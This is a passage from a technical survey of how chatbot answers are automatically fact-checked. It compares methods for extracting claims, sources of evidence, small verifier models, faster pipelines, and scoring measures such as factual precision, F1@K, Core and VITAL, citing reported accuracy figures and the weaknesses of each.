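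They preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgements, and 19 of those preferences were marginal. All three raters agreed on 99 of the 120 texts. They found three main faults in SAFE's lists:

- They included subjective remarks such as "I am 1000% better."
- They split sentences into overlapping claims. One sentence produced separate claims that Longwood House is a place, is a Napoleonic museum, is one of the best such museums, and is one of the best in the world.
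- They contained trivial claims ("3.2 is a number") and vague ones ("All My Sons has key themes").

The result is clear, but the question suited a method designed to leave out uncheckable content. Song and colleagues also used SAFE without its relevance check, to save time and money. That check might have removed some of the trivial claims, although it also removes good ones. The comparison also did not measure how much checkable content each list missed.

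Metropolitansky and Larson measured which information the extracted claims covered, using 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. A model broke each sentence into pieces of information, labelled each piece as checkable or not, and then labelled whether the claims covered it. When the researchers reviewed 80 sentences by hand, they agreed with 97% of the coverage labels. They compared VeriScore, SAFE, their own method Claimify, and DnD, which divides a sentence and adds context in one prompt. All four used GPT-4o.

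| Method | Claims that follow from the text | Checkable pieces covered | Uncheckable pieces left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

VeriScore's lists are clean partly because they are short. They missed 44% of the checkable pieces, and errors in those pieces cannot lower the score. SAFE covered far more, but its lists also included about three quarters of the opinions and other uncheckable material.

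Claimify came closest to doing both by splitting the work into separate steps. A model first removes the uncheckable parts of a sentence, then looks for ambiguity, and then writes the claims. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that AI advanced both fields at each company or only one at each. The model judges whether a group of readers who saw the surrounding text would probably agree on the meaning. If they would not, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any parts that were clear. Other methods either guess the meaning or ignore the ambiguity.

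Dropping the sentence avoids counting the extraction model's wrong guess as the chatbot's error, but it also lets vague answers go unchecked. All these figures come from one collection of answers and one extraction model, and Metropolitansky and Larson designed both the winning method and the test.

### How much context should a claim carry?

A full name may not be enough to make a claim stand alone. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer. If an answer states that she won an athletics medal, a page about another Ann Jansson might seem to confirm it. Writing "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" prevents the mix-up. Adding her birth date and club would also identify her, but then the evidence would have to confirm those details too, and many pages about her don't mention them.

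Gunjal and Durrett want each claim to identify its subject with as little extra information as possible. Among the rewritings that make a claim unambiguous, they choose the one fully supported by the most documents and call it a molecular fact. In practice, GPT-4 Turbo names the claim's subject, uses its stored knowledge to check whether others share the name, and picks a type of detail that would tell them apart, such as a profession. A further prompt has the model add that detail from the answer.

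They tested this on 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name with someone else. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and was based on the right person's page. They also manually examined 25 claims from each rewriting method.

| Version of the claim | Correct verdicts | Correct on unsupported claims | Brief and unambiguous, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic, no added context | 68.7% | 22.4% | – |
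| SAFE's rewriting | 73.4% | 31.9% | 24% |
| Simple rewriting prompt | 76.2% | 33.6% | 16% |
| Molecular | 74.7% | 38.8% | 52% |

Any added context helped. The simple prompt had the highest overall accuracy, but it often added more context than necessary. Molecular facts did best on unsupported claims, although the verifier still got most of those wrong. They also did clearly better in the hand check, but it covered few claims. Metropolitansky and Larson object that the method relies on what the model has memorised about people's names, which can introduce new errors.

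Unnecessary detail in a claim makes errors harder to locate. For example, rewriting can turn "The album was released in 2018" into "The 'Blackpink in Your Area' compilation album was released in 2018". If the evidence confirms the year but doesn't describe the album as a compilation, the verifier rejects the claim even though the date is correct. Gunjal and Durrett generated evidence with such gaps and found this problem in 1.7% of claims rewritten with SAFE's prompt and 9.6% of those rewritten with the simple prompt, so an answer with dozens of claims could easily contain a few such cases.

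Metropolitansky and Larson doubt that people can reliably judge whether a claim has enough context. For example, if a sentence about John Smith's views on electric vehicles is reduced to "John Smith supports government regulations", a fact-checker could find that Smith opposes healthcare regulation and reject the claim. They therefore compare each claim with a version that has as much context as possible, search for evidence on both, and count missing context as a fault only if it affects the outcome. By this test, 80.6% of Claimify's claims were satisfactory using Google search, against 78.2% to 78.4% for the other three methods. With Bing, Claimify's lead over VeriScore was small enough to be due to chance. The four methods differ much more in what they extract than in how well their claims stand alone.

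### Triplets, trained models and whole sentences

Other researchers have changed the form of the claim or how a model learns to write it. RefChecker, a hallucination checker from 2024, replaces sentences with triplets of subject, relation and object, such as (Lena Orvand, founded, Atelier Skarv). The fixed form shows which connection the verifier has to check, but some statements fit it poorly. The Johnson sentence, for example, would need a whole clause as its object to keep its meaning. The parser that Wanner and colleagues tested shows a related risk. It also forced sentences into fixed structures, and it often produced claims that nobody had made. However, they did not test RefChecker, which uses a language model instead of a parser to produce its triplets.

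Another option is to train a model to divide text well. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Meta's Llama with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They first trained it on divisions written by a Llama model about fifty times larger, then improved it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. They rewarded correct formatting, claims that led the verifier to the right verdict, and claims that another model rated highly on a checklist.

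The test used six sets of texts and a fixed verifier, and performance was measured by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported texts. Training raised the small model's score from 69.2% to 71.8%, about the same as the 71.1% scored by the much larger model that taught it.

The reward must be designed carefully, because the model can learn to write fewer, coarser claims. This happened when Magomere and colleagues left out both the teacher's examples and the checklist. The model did better on biographies like those it had trained on, but its score on general-knowledge answers fell from 68.6% to 64.9% or lower.

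Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ElementCheck*, avoid dividing most sentences at all. Their program works as follows:

1. A model selects the checkable sentences and replaces pronouns with names.
2. It lists the pairs of entities that each sentence explicitly links. In "A discovered B in 1970", A and B form such a pair.
3. The program treats the pairs as a graph, with entities as points and links as lines. If the graph is in one piece and no two entities are more than three links apart, the verifier judges the whole sentence.
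4. Otherwise, the verifier judges each pair separately, with the full sentence in view. If it can't settle some pairs, a model rewrites those parts as claims and the program searches again.

ElementCheck and VeriScore were about equally good at telling supported sentences from unsupported ones when tested with GPT-4o-mini on 2,468 sentences that both methods covered. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct verdicts for each label, was 73.8% and 74.4%, respectively. When the verifier also had to separate contradicted sentences from those with too little evidence, ElementCheck scored 57.1% and VeriScore 51.8%. ElementCheck also needed fewer model calls per answer, about 26 compared with 45, but it locates errors less precisely.

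### Scoring the division itself

Researchers have also built automatic measures of how well a text has been divided, so that a program can catch a bad division before checking the claims in it. FactLens contains 733 complex claims with divisions that people corrected by hand. It rates each division as low, medium or high on six qualities: atomicity, coverage, redundancy, readability, sufficiency (whether each claim stands alone) and fabrication (whether the model added anything).

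Mitra and colleagues compared the automatic ratings with human ones on 70 divisions, most of which contained deliberate faults. The correlation was about 0.6 for coverage, atomicity and redundancy, but 0.34 for fabrication and only 0.14 for sufficiency, where 1 is perfect agreement. The weak result for sufficiency fits Metropolitansky and Larson's doubts about judging context by reading the claim. The weak result for fabrication is a practical problem because fabrication was the best predictor of whether the final verdict would be right, among the four qualities that Mitra and colleagues tested together.

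DecMetrics has three measures. Completeness is the estimated probability that the claims together convey the original text. Correctness is the share of claims that follow from it. Semantic entropy measures variety by putting overlapping claims into the same cluster *C* and calculating

*se* = −Σ *P*(*C*) log *P*(*C*)

where *P*(*C*) is the share of claims in that cluster. With natural logarithms, four distinct claims score 1.39. If two of them overlap, the score falls to 1.04, and a text left undivided scores 0.

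Entropy rises with the number of distinct claims, even if they are wrong. One small Llama model had the highest entropy in Huang's test, 2.62, but only 11% of its claims followed from the text. The three measures therefore only make sense together. They also depend on a model that Huang trained to judge whether one statement follows from another. It was right 99% of the time on test data made by the same process as its training data, but only 83% and 72% on two standard test sets, where ready-made models reached about 94%.

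### Can finer division hurt?

Huang also provides some of the clearest evidence against dividing. Huang tested how well seven checkers could classify whether a document supported a claim, using both whole and divided claims. A divided claim passed only if all its parts did. The best checker's balanced accuracy was 74.7% on whole claims and 73.3% after GPT-4 had divided them. GPT-4's division helped three of the seven checkers and hurt three. Huang's own division model, trained to score well on DecMetrics, lowered the accuracy of all seven, so a list of claims can evidently meet the usual quality criteria without making verification more accurate.

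Requiring every part to pass explains some of this loss. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of true claims, and its mistakes are independent. A true sentence then passes 86% of the time if it is divided into three claims, but only 60% of the time if divided into ten. Factual precision averages the verdicts instead, so the same verifier would score a true text at about 95% however it is divided. Huang's results are therefore stronger evidence against using divided claims to accept or reject a whole statement than against using them to calculate factual precision. Division can still distort precision if it invents claims, loses context or adds trivia.

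Magomere and colleagues' comparison shows that a division can be too coarse as well as too fine:

| Division | Claims per text | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DyDecomp, a model trained to decide when to divide | 1.7 | 65.9% |
| Magomere and colleagues' trained model | 8.1 | 71.8% |
| VeriScore's prompt | 8.3 | 69.8% |
| FActScore's prompt | 22.9 | 65.5% |

DyDecomp left most texts nearly whole. On long Copilot answers, it correctly identified 94% of the supported ones but only 8% of the unsupported ones. Magomere and colleagues attribute the low figure to answers that mix true and false statements, because a search on the whole answer rarely finds the evidence against one part of it. Their own model correctly identified half of the unsupported answers but only 61% of the supported ones. No method of dividing the answers did much better than guessing on this set.

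Whether dividing helps also depends on the text. Mitra and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge claims both whole and in pieces, using evidence supplied with each claim. The advantage of dividing grew with the number of pieces. This supports dividing only complicated sentences, as ElementCheck does.

Wang and colleagues' experiments support the same conclusion. When GPT-4o-mini judged each sentence whole, it caught only 16% of the unsupported ones, and doubling the number of search results lowered that share. Checking the linked pairs and searching again for the unsettled parts raised it to 52%, but the share of supported sentences the model accepted fell from 95% to 89%. Some of the gain may come from the new searches rather than from dividing the sentences.

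Limiting the finer check to sentences with complicated graphs cut the share that needed rechecking from 59% to 21%, with no loss of balanced accuracy. But choosing sentences by their graphs may matter little, because when Wang and colleagues sent the same number of sentences to the finer check at random, balanced accuracy was less than one point lower.

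## How is each claim checked, and against what evidence?

Even a well-written claim can get the wrong verdict. The evidence may lack the relevant fact or contain an error, or the verifier may misread it. Researchers use four main kinds of evidence: an encyclopedia, search snippets, the full text of web pages and PDFs, and a document that the user supplied. They fail in different ways, as these invented claims about Lena Orvand show:

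| Evidence | A true claim that fails | A false claim that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | "Atelier Skarv employs 14 people" (only the studio's own website gives the number) | "Orvand runs Atelier Skarv" (she retired last month and nobody has updated the article) |
| Search snippets | "The terminal has a larch roof" (the fact is in a table halfway down a page) | "Orvand won the 2004 Timber Prize" (a snippet shows her name under that heading, but the page is a list of nominees) |
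| Full pages and PDFs | "Orvand turned down a post in Oslo" (the only source is a newspaper article behind a paywall) | "Orvand studied in Rome" (several websites copied the same mistake) |
| Supplied brochure about the terminal | "Orvand was born in Bergen" (the brochure doesn't mention it) | "The terminal opened in 1998" (the brochure has a misprint) |

The verdicts in the last row are wrong only as judgements of factuality. As judgements of groundedness, both are right.

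### Encyclopedias, snippets and full pages

For well-known topics, searching an encyclopedia may work nearly as well as searching the web. *FactAlign* (2024) reports a version of SAFE that searches Wikipedia instead of Google. On questions from 38 topics, its counts of supported claims correlated with the original's at 0.93, and its counts of unsupported claims at 0.82. Some of that agreement probably comes from answer length, since longer answers tend to have more claims of both kinds whichever source is searched.

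Web search covers more topics, but most snippets don't settle the claim. While developing VeriScore, Song and colleagues had annotators judge each search result separately. The first result supported or contradicted the claim in 35.6% of cases, and the tenth in 13.3%. Snippets worked well for statements that an encyclopedia might contain, such as one about when Indigenous women in Australia gained the vote, but badly for claims that connected two things. For example, the claim that Japanese people knew tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era failed because no snippet mentioned both the stuffed tigers and the era.

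Opening a source's full text can reveal evidence that general descriptions of it leave out. Fan and colleagues give the example of a claim that a 2016 review of leptoquarks, a type of hypothetical particle, discusses their effect on a rare particle decay. SAFE found only general descriptions of the review and rejected the claim. A judge that could open the full text found the relevant passage and accepted the claim.

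More text doesn't always help. Wang and colleagues compared ten snippets with passages from full pages, using GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. To get the passages, their program downloaded the top five pages, cut them into pieces and kept the five pieces that best matched the sentence. Balanced accuracy was 55.3% with snippets and 51.1% with the longer passages. The verifier caught 16% of unsupported sentences with snippets and 9% with passages. Snippets also did better, by 70.5% to 65.6%, when the program searched again for the parts it had not settled. Wang and colleagues suggest that the longer passages contained more irrelevant material, which interfered with the verdict.

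The two findings are compatible. In Fan and colleagues' test, the answer names its source, so the program can look in the document that should contain the evidence. Wang and colleagues' program had no named source to look in, and full pages mostly added more text on roughly the right subject. The verifiers also differed, and a stronger model might have handled the extra text better.

### What "unsupported" leaves open

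VeriScore's "contradicted" and "inconclusive" verdicts have counterparts in other programs, usually called "refuted" and "not enough information". VeriScore counts a claim with evidence on both sides as inconclusive, but *OpenFC* (2026) has a fourth verdict, "conflicting evidence", for cases where credible sources disagree about the core of the claim. That verdict would suit the Wikipedia article that gave two years for the start of Tim Fischer's posting. OpenFC's prompt also gives the verifier a cutoff date for evidence, which matters for claims that were true when the model wrote them but may have become false since.

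Claims with several parts can fit two labels at once. Suppose the claim is "Lena Orvand was born in Bergen in 1961", and the search results give 1963 but no birthplace. By VeriScore's definitions, the claim is both contradicted, because of the year, and inconclusive, because of the place. Wang and colleagues' program handles such cases by treating the whole sentence as refuted if any part is refuted.

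Three annotators labelled 320 claims for Song and colleagues, and their labels show how often each verdict occurs. Each annotator labelled 90 claims alone, and all three labelled the remaining 50. All three agreed on 82% of the shared claims, with a kappa of 0.73.

| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 176 | 55% |
| Contradicted | 9 | 2.8% |
| Inconclusive, evidence missing for some part | 128 | 40% |
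| Inconclusive, evidence on both sides | 7 | 2.2% |

Some inconclusive claims were too vague to check. One stated that a systematic review about nicotine had appeared in a certain journal in 2019, without identifying the review. For others, the results didn't mention part of the claim or didn't connect its parts.

Song and colleagues then picked 15 inconclusive claims at random and read the full pages behind the snippets. Two claims were too vague to settle. A notice at the bottom of one page confirmed a third claim, about a piece of Google software. They searched further by hand for the other 12 and found only weak evidence against one, about the chemistry of batteries. The remaining 11 were still inconclusive.

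VeriScore merges the last three rows of the table, so it would count 45% of these claims as unsupported. Even if every search result was accurate, the share of false claims could be anywhere from about 3% to 45%.

Grouping contradicted and inconclusive claims together hides a difference that matters to users. An editor can correct a contradicted claim immediately, but has to find a source for an inconclusive one or delete it. The grouping also makes models harder to compare, because a model that gets well-documented dates wrong can have the same score as one that correctly reports obscure facts.

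There are still reasons to merge the labels. Nine contradicted claims are too few to test a verifier on. Many invented facts will also have no source that contradicts them, because nobody publishes a page saying that Lena Orvand did not win a nonexistent prize. A program that counted only contradicted claims as hallucinations would miss most of these inventions. The three-way choice is also harder. ElementCheck and VeriScore both had much lower balanced accuracy on it than on the two-way choice, although guessing also does worse with three labels (33%) than with two (50%). A program could keep all three verdicts in its output and merge labels only when calculating a score.

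### Checking the source that an answer cites

HalluHard, Fan and colleagues' test, narrows the search for evidence by instructing models to cite a source for every factual statement. Its judge then works in four steps:

1. **Extraction.** A model lists the claims that come with a citation. It skips references with no statement attached, and it skips expressions of uncertainty.
2. **Planned searches.** For each claim, a model writes a query, receives five results and decides whether it has enough evidence. If not, it refines the query, up to a limit of five searches.
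3. **Full-text retrieval.** After each search, the program typically opens up to two web pages and one PDF. It cuts the text into blocks and keeps the most relevant ones, about 1,500 words at most.
4. **Two verdicts.** The judge model, GPT-5-mini, decides whether the cited source exists as described and whether it supports what the answer attributes to it. A claim counts as hallucinated if either check fails. If the model can't decide, the claim goes to another model that runs its own web searches.

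The two verdicts distinguish invented sources from misreported ones. Fan and colleagues give the example of a claim that SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, covers time-sensitive knowledge. The cited paper exists and the citation is correct, so the claim passes the first check, and a program that only looked up references would accept it. It fails the second check because SimpleQA's questions must have answers that do not change over time.

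Under the judge's instructions for legal claims, one wrong citation detail, such as the year or the page, makes the reference fail, and the content then fails automatically. A correct statement of the law with a wrong page number therefore counts as a hallucination. Partial support also counts as failure. However, the judge records no hallucination if a technical problem keeps it from opening the source, and it never examines a false statement that has no citation.

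To test the judge, Fan and colleagues compared its verdicts with those on which two postgraduate students agreed:

| Comparison | Agreement on the reference | Agreement on the content |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues' judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search, with the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |

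The judge scored highest on content, but the test covered only about 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. Its three-point lead over the OpenAI model amounts to three or four claims, and its lead over SAFE to about seven. The margin of error on the 87.9% is roughly six points either way even if the claims were independent, which claims from the same answer seldom are. Adding more claims would have taken much more time, since the students needed about ten hours for these.

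In half of the cases where the judge was right about the content and SAFE was wrong, SAFE had too little text to go on. In the rest, the judges differed in how literally they read the source. One claim attributed advice on helping struggling students to a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck, and added sample questions for a physics class. The judge rejected the claim because the questions were not in the book. The OpenAI model accepted them as illustrations of Dweck's advice, and so did the two students who judged the claim. The two students' disagreements with each other were also mostly about how literally to read the source, so better searching alone won't remove these errors.

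Fan and colleagues also asked a person to review 100 of the judge's verdicts on legal claims. The reviewer agreed with 94% of the verdicts on references and 86% of those on content. This is weaker evidence than the first test, because someone asked to approve or reject a verdict may be inclined to accept it.

For the ten research answers, the judge took about as long as the OpenAI model with web search and cost about a third as much. The searches cost $0.11, and the rest was the cost of running the judge model.

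### Small verifiers for supplied documents

If the evidence is already available, the verifier only has to decide whether a text supports a statement. A small model can learn to do this. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) describes one with 770 million parameters. It reads a document and a sentence and gives a score between 0 and 1, where anything above 0.5 means "supported". If there are several documents, only one has to support the sentence.

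Suitable training examples were hard to find because claims often depend on facts from different parts of a document. Tang and colleagues used GPT-4 to write them. Suppose the claim is that Orvand founded her studio before she turned 30. GPT-4 would write one sentence giving her year of birth, another giving the year she founded the studio, and then a document containing both. A reader must combine the two sentences to verify the claim. GPT-4 would then write a version of the document without one of those sentences, which no longer supports the claim. A model trained on such pairs can't succeed by matching words, because the two documents are nearly the same. Tang and colleagues made 14,000 examples with this and a related method, and added 21,000 from an existing collection.

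The MiniCheck paper compares its model with GPT-4 on about 13,000 checks from ten human-labelled datasets. MiniCheck had a balanced accuracy of 74.7%, and GPT-4 had 75.3%. The whole test cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4 at 2024 prices, excluding the cost of finding the documents. MiniCheck gives no reasons for its verdicts, so a user who gets a low score for a long sentence doesn't know which part failed.

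Accuracy varied widely between the collections included in the averages. MiniCheck's balanced accuracy was 86.2% on one and 59.0% on ExpertQA, which contains answers to questions written by experts. GPT-4 got 59.2% on ExpertQA, hardly better than guessing. Since two such different verifiers did about equally badly, the labels may be part of the problem.

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, examined labels from 14 collections, including those Tang and colleagues had used. They first discarded about 42% of the items because the statement was too vague to verify. Of the 1,749 items left after further filtering, they found that 117 had the wrong label and 159 were ambiguous, together about 16%. One ambiguous item required readers to know that "Red Devils" and "United" both mean the football club Manchester United. Another kind of ambiguity arises when the numbers differ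 slightly, as when the document gives 1000.3 and the statement gives 1000.

Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous items changed the ranking of verifiers. A larger, 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck dropped from second to fifth of nine. Its macro-F1 on the cleaned set was 81.2%, compared with 86.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the nine. It did especially badly on claims that required several steps of reasoning. Seo and colleagues improved a small verifier's performance on such claims by training it on more examples of them.

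The cleaning may have favoured large models somewhat, because Seo and colleagues inspected only items on which at least one of four large models disagreed with the original label. They left those four out of the ranking, and people confirmed every correction, but other large models probably tend to disagree with the same labels. The change in rank is therefore less convincing than the finding that many labels were wrong or debatable.

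### Fewer calls and fewer searches

MiniCheck reduces the compute needed for each check, but it still needs the evidence. A program that searches the web is slow mainly because it takes many steps. *VeriFastScore* reports that VeriScore takes around 100 seconds to check an average answer, which has 14 sentences and 23 claims. This involves about 60 steps: 14 calls to extract the claims, 23 searches, and 23 calls to judge the claims.

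VeriFastScore extracts and checks all the claims in an answer with one model call. The program first uses each sentence of the answer as a search query and combines the resulting snippets, about 186 on average. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters then reads the answer and all the snippets, and writes out the claims with a verdict on each. The developers trained it on claims and verdicts that VeriScore had produced. GPT-4o did badly at the same task when given only a prompt and three examples, so training was necessary.

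The paper's average times, 104 seconds for VeriScore and 23 seconds for VeriFastScore, imply a speed-up of about 4.5 times, not the stated 6.6. Averaging the speed-ups of individual answers might explain the higher figure, but the paper doesn't specify how it was calculated.

VeriFastScore's scores for individual answers had a correlation of 0.80 with VeriScore's, and its average scores for 12 models had a correlation of 0.94. It matched VeriScore less closely on single claims. It reproduced 66% of the claims VeriScore had found with the same verdict and 18% with a different one, and missed 15%. These figures measure agreement with VeriScore, including its mistakes, so they don't show how often either method is right. As a substitute for VeriScore, VeriFastScore is better suited to ranking models than to correcting an answer.

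*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) reduces the number of searches instead. Most programs search for each claim separately, so five claims about Orvand lead to five searches that return many of the same pages. EAVer's model lists the claims, sorts them into groups about the same person or thing, and rates its confidence in each claim as high, medium or low. If its confidence is high for a whole group, it gives its verdicts without searching. Otherwise it searches for the group, writes a short summary of the results and checks all the group's claims against it. The summary stays in the model's context, so the model can use it for later groups too.

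Zheng and colleagues taught small open models this procedure with 1,447 worked examples, which Claude Opus 4.8 wrote after receiving the correct verdicts. The table gives results on FaStFact-Bench, a collection of about 7,000 human-labelled claims, except for the search counts, which are averages over this and a second test set.

| Method | Searches per answer | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims accepted |
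|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | 62.1% | 66% |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 64.6% | 47% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 60.9% | 50% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 65.0% | 36% |
| EAVer, with Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 74.1% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 without search | 0 | 70.7% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | 0 | 72.2% | 42% |

EAVer had the highest macro-F1 and used about 80% fewer searches than VeriFastScore, which used the second fewest. However, it accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims, which is a serious weakness for anyone trying to find the errors in a single answer.

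The bottom rows show that GPT-4.1 alone, with no search, had a higher macro-F1 than FActScore, SAFE or VeriScore, even though all three ran on GPT-4.1 in this test. Searching did help FActScore and VeriScore catch more unsupported claims, so their lower scores must partly come from rejecting supported ones. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the methods were judged on different sets of claims. Zheng and colleagues scored only claims that matched one on the human list, and far fewer of FActScore's claims matched than of EAVer's or GPT-4.1's.

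The second test set shows that such verdicts can be unstable. Its labels came from VeriScore's own pipeline, but when Zheng and colleagues reran VeriScore with GPT-4.1, its macro-F1 against those labels was only 63.4%. A different model and newer search results may both have contributed.

Skipping searches makes sense only if the model's confidence indicates which claims need one. On the second test set, EAVer's verdicts were right for 85% of high-confidence claims, 67% of medium-confidence claims and 80% of low-confidence claims. Zheng and colleagues suggest that medium-confidence claims often concern familiar subjects, where broad searches return confusing pages. For example, Albert Einstein received the 1921 Nobel Prize in 1922, so many pages mention both years. Low-confidence claims tend to contain rare names or technical terms, which make searches more precise.

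The high-confidence group still had a 15% error rate, and a program that skips the search cannot catch these errors. But when Zheng and colleagues removed the confidence rule, searches on FaStFact-Bench rose from 4.1 to 7.7 per answer and macro-F1 fell from 74.1% to 72.2%. The search rule can also depend on the type of claim. The verifier in *MedSNIP* (2026), a medical fact-checking project, must search whenever a claim contains a dose, percentage or other specific number, however confident the model is.

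## What does the final score reward, and what does it leave out?

Factual precision is the simplest way to turn the verdicts into a score, but even if every verdict is right, a model can raise its precision by writing less. "Lena Orvand is an architect" is a poor biography, yet its precision is 100%, compared with 75% for the eight-claim answer about the same invented architect.

Refusals can also raise a score when the formula leaves them out, as FActScore's does. Suppose a model's precision is 80% on 50 famous people and 20% on 50 obscure ones. It scores 50% if it answers every prompt and 80% if it declines the prompts about obscure people.

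Min and colleagues recommend reporting precision together with the share of prompts a model declines to answer and the average number of claims per answer. In their automatic test on 500 biographies, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, but GPT-4 made about 61 claims per answer and ChatGPT made 37. Alpaca and Vicuna, two small open models of the time, both had a precision of around 40%, but Alpaca made 17 claims per answer and Vicuna made 46.

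### Adding a measure of quantity

F1@K combines precision with the number of supported claims. Wei and colleagues introduced it with SAFE, and Song and colleagues adopted it for VeriScore. Let *S* be the number of supported claims in an answer, *T* the number of all its claims, and *K* the number of supported claims that earns full marks for quantity. Then

*P* = *S* ÷ *T*

*R* = min(*S* ÷ *K*, 1)

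F1@K = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

An answer with no supported claims scores 0, and a model's score is the average over its answers. Papers call *R* "recall", although it only counts claims and doesn't compare them with the facts the question calls for.

With *K* = 10, the Orvand answer has *P* = 0.75 and *R* = 0.6, so it scores 0.67. If the chatbot adds six trivial true claims, such as "Lena Orvand is a person" and "Tromsø is a city in Norway", 12 of its 14 claims are supported and the score rises to 0.92, although the reader has learned nothing new about Orvand. An answer with only two claims, both true, scores 0.33.

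| Answer | Supported claims | *K* = 2 | *K* = 10 | *K* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 of 8 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Original plus six trivial truths | 12 of 14 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Two true claims only | 2 of 2 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.18 |

F1@K solves the problem of very short answers if *K* is high enough, but it rewards padding. The cap on *R* doesn't prevent this, because adding trivial true claims still raises *P*. VeriScore's restriction to verifiable claims doesn't prevent it either, because irrelevant facts can be verifiable.

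The choice of *K* can also change which answer scores higher. For each type of request, Song and colleagues set *K* to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they tested. Adding several models that write long answers would therefore raise *K* and lower the scores of models whose answers had not changed. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) object in *Beyond Precision* that model behaviour can't show how many facts a good answer needs, since that depends on the question and on how much detail the user wants.

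When *S* is no greater than *K*, the formula simplifies to 2*S* ÷ (*T* + *K*), so an answer with exactly *K* claims gets a score equal to its precision. If *K* is set to the median, F1@K is in effect precision, lowered for answers with fewer claims than the median and raised for answers with more.

The simplified formula also shows when guessing helps. With *K* = 10, the Orvand answer would score 0.71 if it left out the year of birth, 0.78 if it gave the correct year, and 0.67 if it gave a wrong one. Stating a year therefore raises the expected score if the model has more than a 35% chance of being right. Under precision alone, the chance would have to be above 86%.

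Longer answers don't always score higher. *Only Say What You Know* describes a way of training models to leave out statements they rate as unreliable. This training made the answers of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 63% shorter and raised its average F1@K on five test sets from 65.6% to 70.6%. Shorter answers can score higher because cutting false claims raises *P* without lowering *R*.

### Removing claims that add nothing

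The obvious remedy for padding is to remove it before calculating the score. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, describe a program that does this between extraction and verification:

1. A model checks which claims follow from the text they came from, and which claims imply one another. "Orvand was born in Bergen in 1961" implies "Orvand was born in 1961", so the program can keep only one of them.
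2. Each claim *c* gets the weight −log *P*(*c*), where *P*(*c*) is the estimated probability of the claim given only obvious statements, such as that the subject is a person, exists and is famous. The more obvious the claim, the closer its weight is to zero.
3. The program keeps the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim implies another. It drops claims that the obvious statements already imply.

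The same weights can deny a model credit for asserting every possibility. If an answer states both that a coin landed heads and that it landed tails, ordinary precision gives it 0.5. Core selects the less probable combined claim, that the coin landed both heads and tails, and gives the answer 0.

Step 3 would remove "Lena Orvand is a person", but it might keep "Tromsø is a city in Norway", because that doesn't follow from anything obvious about Orvand. For such cases, the program can multiply the weight by a relevance judgement of 0 or 1.

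Jiang and colleagues tested Core by falsifying about half of the supported claims in a set of biographies and then mixing in uninformative or repetitive sentences. With enough filler, the falsified biographies had higher FActScores than the originals, but this never happened when Core was used. For biographies from a model trained to write only uninformative text, Core lowered the average score from 83.0% to 36.2%, while for ordinary biographies it lowered the score only from 54.0% to 49.6%.

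On ordinary medical answers, which the researchers scored with SAFE, Core lowered precision from 83.4% to 71.3%. The researchers had no human labels for which claims should count, so it isn't clear how much of the drop comes from removing obvious statements and how much from mistakes by the models that judge implication. Scores with and without Core are therefore not comparable.

### Claims that matter more than others

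Core's weights measure how surprising a claim is, which may have little to do with what the user wanted to know. If someone asks how many planets the solar system has, a chatbot could describe all eight correctly and give the total as nine. Its precision would be high even though it got the answer wrong.

Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, measured how much such an error affects the score. They had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions and requests, then write two altered versions of each answer, one without the most important piece of information and one with that piece falsified. In an answer about Geronimo's tribe, "Apache" became "Sioux". For their alternative measures, called VITAL, GPT-4o labels each claim as vital, okay or less important to the question, regardless of whether it is true. Only the vital claims count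 toward the score. The table shows the results for questions with one specific answer.

| Measure | Original answer | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Precision of vital claims | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Answers with an unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |

Most of the difference between the first two rows comes from the number of claims being scored. The original answers had about 22 claims, of which about four were vital. One false claim lowers a score based on all 22 by 4.5 points, but lowers a score based on only the vital claims by about 23. Answers to open requests, such as biographies, had about 11 vital claims, and the advantage of scoring only vital claims nearly vanished. Falsifying the key fact in those answers lowered vital precision from 82.7% to 75.4% and FActScore from 83.6% to 78.8%.

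In the bottom row, nine out of ten falsified answers are flagged, but so are almost half of the unaltered ones, some of which may contain real errors. The test also favours VITAL somewhat, because GPT-4o both chose the facts to alter and judged which claims were vital.

A finer scheme would give every claim a numerical weight, but Wanner and colleagues leave open how to set the weights. They suggest the weights may depend on the topic and on what users want. For example, nobody has established whether a person's birthplace matters more than their occupation in a biography.

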